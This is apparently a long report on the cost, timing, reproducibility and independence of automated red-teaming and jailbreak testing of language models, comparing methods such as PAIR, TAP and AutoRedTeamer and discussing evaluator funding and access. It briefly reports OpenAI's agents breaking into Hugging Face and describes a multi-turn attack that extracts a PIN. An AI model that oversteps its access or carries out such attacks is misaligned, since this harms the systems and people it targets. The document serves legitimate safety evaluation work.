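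If a person has to confirm each failure, the attacker's price matters less. Fifteen minutes of work at $60 an hour adds $15 per finding. An attacker at one-twentieth the price, with the same 50% success rate as the expensive one, would reduce the cost of a confirmed finding from $20.10 to $17.22, a saving of only 14%. But when a test runs thousands of conversations and finds few failures, there is little to confirm, so model costs make up most of the total.

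#### Calls, tokens and money

Papers often report the number of calls to a model instead of a price. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that records which combinations of attacks have worked and uses that record to choose the next one, and claims a 46% reduction in computation. This matches the drop from PAIR's 26 calls per goal to AutoRedTeamer's 14 on Llama 3.1 70B. However, the two methods used attackers with different prices, so the saving in money could be larger or smaller than 46%.

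Dividing the calls per goal by the ASR gives a rough cost per success, measured in calls:

| Method | Calls per success, Llama 3.1 70B | Calls per success, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 43 | 625 |
| TAP | 1,270 | about 14,500 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 12 | about 12,900 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 17 | 43 |

PAIR made almost the same number of calls per goal against both targets (26 and 25), but its ASR fell from 60% to 4%, so each success took over 14 times as many calls. The figures for Claude are imprecise because most methods hardly ever succeeded. The table leaves out the calls made in advance to develop the attacks, about 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 82 for AutoRedTeamer. Spreading AutoDAN-Turbo's development calls over the 240 test goals would raise its calls per success on Llama from 12 to about 385.

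Choosing attacks better can save more than using a cheaper attacker. Against GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer used about 19,000 tokens and had an attack success rate of 69%. When it chose attacks at random, it used 23,000 tokens and its success rate fell to 12%. Tokens per success therefore rose about sevenfold, from 28,000 to 192,000, although the same model wrote the attacks.

Another way to account for cost is to adjust the ASR. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives each success a score that falls from 1 to 0.8 as the attack uses more of its permitted steps, and gives every failure 0. This separates quick successes from slow ones, but it doesn't help a tester choose between attackers with different prices, because it counts calls to the target and ignores what the attacker costs. It also treats a failure after one step the same as a failure that used every permitted step.

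### Petri's advice on choosing models

Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the guide to using Petri, says the auditor usually consumes the most tokens, because it sees the full history and reasons about its next action in every turn. The attacker in the worked example likewise accounts for 55% of the tokens. The guide recommends a strong auditor that can reason, even though the auditor is the obvious place to save money, and calls a weak auditor the most common cause of disappointing audits. This is practical advice from the tool's maintainers, and the guide gives no measurements to support it.

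The guide recommends choosing the target based on the research question rather than cost, and using the strongest available model as the judge. A weaker judge gives noisier scores, which can hide differences between targets. It also saves little in an audit, because the judge reads each transcript only once. In the worked example, a judge at a twentieth of the price would save about $0.13 per conversation. The guide suggests a cheaper model only for the optional realism filter, which checks whether the auditor's actions look plausible.

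Meridian Labs names two main ways to control the cost of an audit. One is to lower the number of turns. The other is compaction, which shortens the history when it grows too long but loses some detail. A tester can use either with a strong auditor.

A poor auditor can also waste the rest of the budget. The guide tells testers to look for audits in which the auditor failed or got stuck in a loop, and to drop or repeat them, because their scores don't reflect the target's behaviour. If an auditor cost a twentieth as much and a quarter of its audits were unusable, the cost per usable audit would rise from $1.11 to $1.48. That is still well below $2.55, so the stronger argument against a cheap auditor is that it fails to bring out some misbehaviour in audits that look usable.

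### Time

An attacker can't write its next message until it has read the target's reply, so the turns of a conversation have to run in sequence. If both models write 60 tokens per second, each turn of the worked example takes about 25 seconds for the attacker and 10 for the target, and 20 turns take nearly 12 minutes. Doubling the attacker's speed would reduce this to about seven and a half minutes. Smaller models often write faster, so a cheaper attacker may save time as well as money. Testers can also pay for Anthropic's fast mode, which produces output up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. This could cut the conversation to under seven minutes, but would raise the attacker's cost without caching from $1.52 to $3.04.

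Separate conversations can run at the same time. Running 500 conversations one after another would take about four days, but running them 50 at a time would take about two hours. The attacker's speed therefore matters less in a large test than in a single long audit.

According to Meridian Labs, the provider's rate limit (the amount of use it allows in a given period), not the tester's own computers, usually determines how many conversations can run at once. If the tester sends too many requests at the same time, the provider rejects some, and retrying them slows the whole test. The 500 conversations involve reading 214 million tokens. If one provider allowed two million tokens per minute for both models together, the test would take at least 107 minutes, however fast the models were. With an attacker from another provider that had an equal limit of its own, the test could take less than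 an hour. A separate attacker would then save time even if it cost as much as a copy of the target.

A test that uses fewer calls can still take longer. On Llama 3.1 70B, AutoRedTeamer needed fewer calls per goal than PAIR but took almost three times as long (4 hours 25 minutes compared with 1 hour 36 minutes). TAP took 6 hours 14 minutes.

### Writing attacks once and replaying them

Replaying stored attacks removes the attacker's running cost. The 20-turn test then costs $1.03 for the target without caching, plus the cost of the judge. Replaying a single prompt costs much less, about $0.014 for a 400-token prompt and a 600-token reply. Anthropic also charges half price for requests that don't need an immediate answer. This discount suits a collection of single prompts but is of little use for a live conversation, where each turn has to wait for the previous reply.

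Reusing attacks spreads the cost of writing them over many targets. After the initial $115.85, *AutoRISE* could test each additional model for $1 to $3. Replaying attacks also helps to check whether a developer has fixed a known failure and to compare models on identical inputs. It works best when the attack is self-contained, such as a single prompt or an instruction hidden in an email.

A recorded conversation is harder to reuse because each message depends on the original target's replies. In the help-desk example, the target revealed that the PIN began with a 7, and the attacker put that digit on a maintenance form. A different target might never reveal the digit, so the form would make little sense in that conversation. The replay would then fail even if an attacker that adapted to the new target could have obtained the PIN.

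Wallace and colleagues gave a helpful-only model a fixed number of calls to a target and compared independent attempts with attempts that built on earlier results. Building on earlier results gave a higher ASR, and the advantage grew with the number of calls. It also costs more for the same number of calls, because the attacker has to reread its earlier attempts. With the message lengths of the worked example, no caching and a new conversation with the target each time, 20 attempts in sequence would cost about $1.79 and 20 independent ones about $1.03. Independent attempts can also run at the same time.

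*T-MAP* tested transfer by replaying attacks found on GPT-5.2 and counting a success if at least one of five runs caused the full harmful action. The attacks worked on most of the other models, and most often on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model also made by OpenAI. Running an attack five times costs five times as much as running it once, but may still cost less than a new search. Stored attacks become less effective as developers improve their models. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other GPT models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

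A tester can combine the two methods by replaying stored prompts first and paying for an adaptive attacker only on goals where no replay succeeds. If replays succeed on 40 of 100 goals, running 20-turn conversations on the remaining 60 costs $153, compared with $255 for all 100. This is enough to measure the attack success rate but not coverage, because the tester stops searching each of those 40 goals after one successful attack.

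## Reproducing and comparing results

A tester who replays stored prompts against one target and runs a live attacker against another cannot compare the two success rates, because the targets faced different tests. The same problem arises, less visibly, when each developer uses a copy of its own model as the attacker. Success rates are comparable only if the attacker was the same in both tests or the testers know how the attackers differ.

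Test results can depend heavily on the choice of attacker, and a weak attacker can make targets look far safer than they are. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four attackers the same 70 goals and the same nine targets. DeepSeek-R1 obtained an answer with the highest harm rating on 90% of the goals, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of goals out of 70, so a goal apparently counts if at least one of the nine targets gives such an answer. Qwen3 did badly largely because it revealed its plans to the target or lost track of whether it was the attacker or the target.

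### A ranking that reverses

Suppose that two attackers, A and B, each try the same goals against two targets, X and Y:

| | Target X | Target Y | Attacker's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Attacker B | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Target's average | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

With attacker A, X looks less robust than Y. With attacker B, the ranking reverses.

Now suppose that each target is attacked only by its own copy, so the tester has correct figures but only half of the table. If A is a copy of X and B a copy of Y, the tester sees 30% for X and 25% for Y and concludes that X is less robust. If A is instead a copy of Y and B a copy of X, the tester sees 15% for X and 20% for Y and concludes that Y is less robust.

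A crossed design, in which every attacker is tested against every target, supplies the missing results. The row averages measure the attackers' strength, and A is five points stronger than B. The column averages measure the targets' robustness, and X and Y are equal. If only strength and robustness affected the results, A would succeed on 25% of goals against either target and B on 20%. Each actual figure is five points above or below that. This difference is the interaction, the part of a result specific to a particular pairing of attacker and target. Here it accounts for the whole difference between X and Y, so the tester should report which attacker works better against which target and not rank the targets.

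Large interactions occur in practice. For *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built software that turns published descriptions of attacks into working code, then ran 30 attack methods against ten targets with the same goals and judge. The average attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but single methods ranged from 0% to 94%. GPT-OSS-120B looked much safer, with an average of 9% and no successes for half the methods, but one method succeeded on 82% of goals.

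The ranking of attack types also seemed to reverse. Against GPT-4, methods that revise a prompt based on the target's reply, as PAIR does, averaged 71.5%, and methods that generate many candidates and keep the best averaged 45.0%. Against GPT-5.1, the averages were 26.8% and 50.9%. However, the second type includes only five methods, and two of them are versions of a single method that scored 90% and 94% against GPT-5.1. The other three must have averaged about 23%, so the order would not have changed without those two versions.

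Fang and colleagues varied the attack method more than the attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues varied the model across about 600 pairs but kept only the best of four methods for each pair, which hides interactions of this kind. Training an attacker can also create an interaction. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers against one target and tried them on another, the attacks transferred less well to Gemma 3 12B than to Qwen3-8B, at least on familiar kinds of goals.

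Adding goals does not remove an interaction. Anand (2026) shows this for judges in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, and the same algebra applies to attackers:

error variance = (target-by-goal variance ÷ number of goals) + (target-by-attacker variance ÷ number of attackers) + smaller terms

With one attacker, adding more goals does not shrink the second term. Testing ten thousand goals would give very precise estimates of attacker A's 30% and 20% but would not show that attacker B reverses them. In Anand's data on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77, and one judge could not reach the conventional standard of reliability with any number of questions. This limit almost disappeared when judges picked the better of two answers instead of giving marks, so its size depends on the design. Anand did not study attackers, and the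 size of the effect for them is unknown.

### Sampling error

Any list of goals is a sample of the goals a tester could have chosen. The usual 95% margin of error for an ASR of p on n goals is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For an ASR of 20% on 100 goals, this gives about 8 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes 400 goals.

The difference between two rates has a larger margin of error than either rate alone. If each figure in the example comes from a separate set of 100 goals, the margin on each attacker's ten-point gap between X and Y is about 12 points, so either gap could be due to chance. The reversal is better supported than either gap, because the two gaps differ by 20 points, with a margin of about 16.

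Using the same goals for both targets usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that attacker A succeeds against both targets on 18 goals, against X alone on 12 and against Y alone on two. The success rates are still 30% and 20%, but the margin of error on the gap falls to about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Readers can do this calculation only if the tester publishes the result for each goal.

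Hagendorff and colleagues report margins of error for their four attackers. DeepSeek-R1's interval runs from 81% to 95% and Grok 3 Mini's from 77% to 93%. These overlap too much to tell from 70 goals which of the two is stronger. Qwen3 235B, at 7% to 23%, is clearly the weakest.

These margins cover only the choice of goals. The attacker and the target both generate text partly at random, so a second run on the same goals can give a different ASR. Measuring this variation requires repeating the whole test. Anand's audit of 628 AI papers found that fewer than one in four state whether the researchers ran their evaluation more than once.

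Repeat runs can also mislead if the system returns stored replies instead of generating new ones. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges was storing their answers, so 99.8% of the repeats at first came back identical to the original and the judges looked almost perfectly consistent. Prompt caching doesn't cause this problem, because the model still writes a new reply. Petri's option to store replies is off by default, but a tester who wants to measure random variation should check that no other part of the system is storing them.

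### Three instruments and how they age

A tester who wants to compare targets over several years needs an instrument that lasts. There are three common choices:

| Instrument | What a tester can rerun | What changes or disappears | How it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight attacker, stored by the tester | The same attacker, which adapts afresh to each target | Nothing, if the tester also keeps the software and settings | New targets become more capable than the attacker |
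| Commercial model reached over the internet | The same attacker, while the provider still offers that version | The version, its safeguards and the terms of use | The provider retires it, and its successor is a different instrument |
| Frozen set of prompts | Exactly the same inputs | Nothing in the prompts | Developers train on the prompts or on similar ones, and the prompts can't adapt |

The first standard benchmarks for jailbreaks date from 2024. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes HarmBench as a common framework for comparing automated attacks, with its own trained classifiers as judges. JailbreakBench standardized the goals and scoring and published the attack prompts. Anyone who kept a copy of Vicuna-13B or Mixtral 8x7B, the usual attacker models of that period, can still run it, but neither would be a serious test for most current models.

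Attack methods also become outdated. When Fang and colleagues reran TAP, a method from 2023, it succeeded on 86% of goals against GPT-4o but on none against GPT-5.1, where another method reached 94%. Zhou and colleagues report near-zero success rates for older methods against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while their own method reached 28%. A benchmark that used only the old methods would have made these targets look almost unbreakable.

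Testers can be sure of keeping access to an open-weight model only if they have their own copy of the weights. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, chose ten open-weight targets for its 2026 jailbreak benchmark and ran them through a hosting company. Shortly afterwards, the company changed its catalogue and two of the ten became unavailable there. A tester who rents an open-weight attacker from such a company could lose access to it in the same way.

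Commercial models can make results harder to reproduce. Their outputs can vary under identical settings, as Fang and colleagues warn, and their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing, which is one reason MLCommons left closed models out of its first full release. An attacker kept for its developer's internal use is even harder to check. Wallace and colleagues want GPT-Red to work as a "drop-in" attacker against any target, including future models. This could give OpenAI a consistent series of measurements, but outsiders could not repeat them.

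Before a provider retires an attacker model, the tester can run it and its successor against the same targets so that old and new results can be compared. Suppose the old attacker succeeded on 20% of goals against last year's model, and its successor succeeds on 35% against that same model. If the successor then succeeds on 25% of goals against this year's model, the model has improved, even though 25% looks worse than the 20% in last year's report. The tester should make this comparison on several targets, because the difference between the two attackers can vary by target.

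The MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026, is a current frozen set. It transforms 264 harmful requests with 12 known attack methods and tests eight targets on both the plain and the transformed versions. The results exclude one method because the judge could not score it properly. Across the other 11 methods, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% for transformed ones.

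The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress, since the targets, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. In the new version, the three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure. Three of the five larger models did better under attack than on plain requests, which pulled the average down. Those three may be robust, or may have failed to understand the transformed requests.

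Some of the benchmark's more detailed results are based on few observations. Violent crimes show the largest gap, but the 1.6% rate of unsafe replies to plain requests in that category is three replies out of 192, and those 192 came from only 24 different requests.

MLCommons keeps the transformed prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. It also bars any model that helped to create the attacks from being a target, because prompts tuned on a model may be unusually effective against it. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, helped to write the prompts for one attack and choose the settings for others, but the benchmark still tested it under a slightly different name. Maple and colleagues calculate that leaving out the attack it helped to write would lower its rate of unsafe replies by less than ten points and would not change its grade. They plan to match models by their weights in future,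 because hosting companies' names for models are unreliable.

A fixed set of attacks becomes a weaker test over time, and keeping it secret only slows this. Dziemian and colleagues withhold most of the 2,679 attacks from their prompt-injection competition and run them for others on request. But they also give each developer the attacks on its own models, which makes the set a weaker test of that developer's next model, just as GPT-Red became a weaker test of GPT-5.6. The researchers plan to hold new competitions every quarter. New attacks make the test difficult again, but the results can't be compared directly with earlier ones, so here too it helps to include some of the old attacks in each round.

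### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. First, the two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence. Second, each rate must estimate its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first problem is a study that reported an ASR of 89% for its new attack and 31% for GCG against a Llama 2 model. The new attack had 392 chances per goal, while GCG had one scored reply. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better. They also sent a small Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of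 the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Most of the purpose-built attacks in an earlier study of the same model had scored below 60% with about the same number of attempts, although that study used a different judge. A new attack should therefore have to beat repeating the unaltered request the same number of times.

A test can be invalid because of the goals it gives the attacker. Complying with any request on one published list was supposed to violate OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the list's ten requests about political activities and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. A high attack success rate on such a list is weak evidence that the target is unsafe.

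It can also fail in the judge. The expected reading is:

measured ASR = share of failures the judge catches × true ASR + share of safe replies it flags × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose that two targets both truly fail on half the goals. On the first target's replies, the judge catches 76% of failures and flags 16% of safe replies. On the second's, it catches 90% and flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. In a similar case, judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive way of replying safely as a failure, but rarely made that mistake with other models. A tester should therefore check the judge's errors on each target separately, even when using the same judge for every target.

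The MLCommons benchmark shows how hard this is. Compared with human labels, its judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. According to the formula, a judge with those error rates would report at least 37.9% of replies as unsafe, even for a perfectly safe target. But it reported only 11.1% and 18.7% in the main test, so it must have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of safe replies there than in the labelled set. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the main results. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may differ between attacks and targets, and they advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

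### Comparing audits

Scores from an open-ended audit have no natural unit, so comparing them depends even more on keeping the test setup the same. Meridian Labs advises Petri users to interpret the differences between runs rather than the absolute scores. Judges are poorly calibrated across dimensions but fairly consistent within a single scoring rubric. If a tester changes the rubric partway through, even slightly, the comparison is invalid until every target has been scored with the new version.

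Petri also scores the auditor's performance, and Meridian Labs tells testers to check these scores before comparing targets. Rerunning a failed audit is safer than dropping it. If the auditor fails mostly in difficult scenarios, and more often with one target than another, dropping the failed audits means the targets are no longer compared on the same mix of scenarios. Testers should at least report how many audits they dropped for each target.

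The guide's example comparison uses the same auditor and judge, both Claude models, for all six targets. Three targets are from OpenAI and three are from Anthropic, and one of the Anthropic targets is the same model as the auditor. Repeating the comparison with an auditor from another developer would show whether the ranking depends on this overlap.

### What a report has to state

Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 published results under the original conditions. Their attack success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, which is within the sampling error of a test with 100 goals, but individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. They made a second attempt only when a result was far below the published one, so the attacks may be slightly harder to reproduce than these figures suggest.

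For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions written from the paper alone with versions written from the paper and the original code. The average attack success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one complicated attack the difference was almost 49 percentage points. Most of the gain came from details that the papers left out, such as default settings and rules for retrying.

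For others to repeat a test and compare its results, a report has to state:

- the exact version of the attacker, where the tester ran it and on what dates, its relation to each target, and any targets or attacks used in its training
- the attacker's instructions, code and settings, including its retry rules
- the exact version of the target, its system prompt and settings, any filters around it, and whether its developer trained it on attacks from the same attacker
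- the goals, how the tester chose them, and what counts as a failure
- the number of attempts per goal, the maximum length of a conversation, the rule for stopping, and how the tester combined attempts into one ASR
- the judge's version, instructions and rubric, with its error rates for each target and type of attack
- the result for every goal and every pairing of attacker and target, the number of complete runs, and the margins of error
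- the number of attacker refusals, technical faults and failed audits, and how the tester treated them

Some of the material needed to reproduce results is dangerous to publish, and publishing a fixed set of prompts also makes it useful for less time. MLCommons publishes its procedure, scoring rules and overall error rates. It shares the prompts, replies and exact judge settings only with authorised reviewers, who can check the results without making the attacks public.

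## Who chooses, runs and pays for the attacker

A test report can name the attacker, its version and its settings without showing how independent the test was. Using another company's attacker can make a test technically more independent, but managerial and financial independence depend on who chose the attacker, set its budget and decided what to publish. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from suppliers they choose.

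### How honest decisions can bias a test

When a developer attacks its new model with a rival's model, the developer's staff still have to choose the rival. Hagendorff and colleagues found that attackers vary widely in strength. Even if everyone involved wants an accurate result, the staff might pick a weak attacker because it is cheap or because they already know how to run it, and the test would then find few failures.

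The staff also write the attacker's instructions. They will tend to test for failures they have already thought of, which are the ones they are most likely to have trained out of the model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that, after Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said that designing test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all.

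A manager then sets the budget. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a test of 500 conversations has a 39% chance of producing it, and a test of 3,000 has a 95% chance. At $2.55 per conversation, the figure worked out earlier for 20 turns, the tests cost $1,275 and $7,650. A manager may choose the smaller test only to save money, but it will probably miss the failure.

Short deadlines have the same effect. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ultimately got four days. Under AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because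 the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Checking the results can also introduce bias, since people look harder at a surprising failure than at a pass. Suppose the judge flags 40 of 1,000 conversations as failures. The developer's staff reread those 40 and correctly reject ten as false alarms. Nobody rereads the other 960, which include 20 failures the judge missed. The corrections lower the reported failure rate from 4% to 3%, moving it further from the true rate of 5%.

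Finally, whoever decides what to publish can understate the attack success rate (ASR) without changing any data. If five equally strong attackers, each with a true ASR of 20%, are tested on separate sets of 100 goals, the lowest of the five results will be about 15% on average by chance alone. A developer that publishes only that result and treats the other four as trial runs understates the ASR by about five points.

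Redaction can also weaken an outsider's report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The redactions left METR's conclusion in place, but readers have to take more of it on trust. In a safety test, similar redactions could hide which attacks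 worked, leaving readers unable to judge how thorough the attacker had been.

### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

Evaluators have tried to take several of these decisions away from developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. In September 2026 it added an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which covers outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the head of Meridian Labs, which helps run Petri.

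SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains publicly how it applies the standard. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, quotes several of AEF-1's clauses in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The table combines these accounts with the terms of the letter.

| Subject | AEF-1 and SecureBio's use of it | September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The target's developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator, or has other significant business with it |
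| Payment | SecureBio discloses any funding and refuses money that depends on its results | No payment or other reward that depends on the findings |
| Access | Often at least 20 business days; SecureBio also asks for versions without safeguards | The same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data |
| Editorial control | SecureBio chooses its methods and writes its own report; developers may point out confidential information but may not hide bad results | Full editorial control, with time-limited redactions for a few reasons such as security and privacy |

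A fixed fee is compatible with both columns, and SecureBio sometimes asks for-profit companies to cover its costs. The letter is stricter about other business ties. In mid-September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. NPR notes that Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, the kind of tie the signatories want to exclude.

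The letter doesn't mention the models that evaluators use as attackers or judges. Its closest provision entitles embedded evaluators to the same tools the company's own risk assessors have, and these could include a helpful-only model or a trained attacker like GPT-Red. The clauses of AEF-1 that SecureBio and Bak-Coleman discuss concern the evaluating organisation, its staff and its access to the target. An evaluator could therefore meet all five of the letter's conditions while using only a copy of the target to attack it. The letter's call for transparency about methods would probably require the evaluator to name the attacker, but readers would have to work out how closely it was related to the target.

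### Funding, job offers and future access

Donations fund METR, and it accepts no compensation for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Under METR's policy of not accepting compensation, OpenAI would have paid no fee for METR's August 2026 report on the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI did give METR access to its internal records, which METR couldn't have bought elsewhere. METR has acknowledged that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports.

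Bak-Coleman thinks the problem goes beyond fees. In an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces links between the Forum's members and the AI industry. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He then applies the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. He expects people to answer that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He responds that good individual intentions don't fix the structure, because the public also has to believe that the evaluators are independent. The Institute of Medicine's committee gave the same reason for its rules on doctors.

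People involved in the Forum replied to this essay by pointing him to AEF-1, and he wrote the second essay about what he found there. One question in the standard is whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation. Bak-Coleman observes that someone who left the developer last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company, and the answer on METR's checklist was still "No". The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

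The clause on control also covers only the company whose model is under test. In 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded evaluator. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

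Future access is harder to regulate. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who worries that the company will never hire him or invite him back after an unfavourable report. Even without a threat from the company, this worry might lead him to use milder scenarios or give a borderline transcript the benefit of the doubt. The letter's signatories want protection from retaliation and funding that continues after unfavourable findings, but a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

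Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. The letter rules out ownership by any frontier company, including the target developer's rivals. AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which would seem to cover a pending job offer even though the checklist has no question about one. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the METR case comes from METR's own disclosures. But disclosing a conflict still leaves the person who has it in place.

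Robin Bloomfield, founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, gave a more general defence to NPR, saying that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, has had trouble finding enough researchers. Banning everyone with a past connection could leave nobody able to run a strong attacker. One compromise would be to adapt a rule that Bak-Coleman cites from two American heart associations, which lets panel members with ties to an affected company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendation. An evaluator with a pending job offer could then help to build the attacker while colleagues score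 the transcripts and write the conclusions.

Other proposals would change who provides the money. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, and the Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and arrange their funding. Either would make evaluators less financially dependent on the developer whose model they test. The fund would also have to cover tokens and computing, or evaluators would still depend on individual companies for their attacker models.

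### From pledges to agreements

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

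OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "deep access" to its models and internal systems. The details, as set out by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are more limited:

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
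| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements give them much less than the employee-level access Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, for example, and none of them will check whether the company follows its safety commitments.

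Outside testers have more say over the attacker than over the target. METR sets its own priorities within the selected training run and can design its own experiments to draw out misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* likewise describes outside teams as applying their own methods. But OpenAI agreed to open only the selected run to METR in the first phase, so even an excellent attacker won't find failures that arose outside it. OpenAI also provides the computing for Apollo's and Transluce's tests, so it partly decides how large those attacks are.

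Anthropic has gone further with METR by giving six of the group's researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block their reports and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

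Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval, while those in the lowest, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission. SecureBio's rules forbid developers to redact unfavourable findings, but this does little if the developer can withhold the entire report. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's tier as well as its name.

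### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

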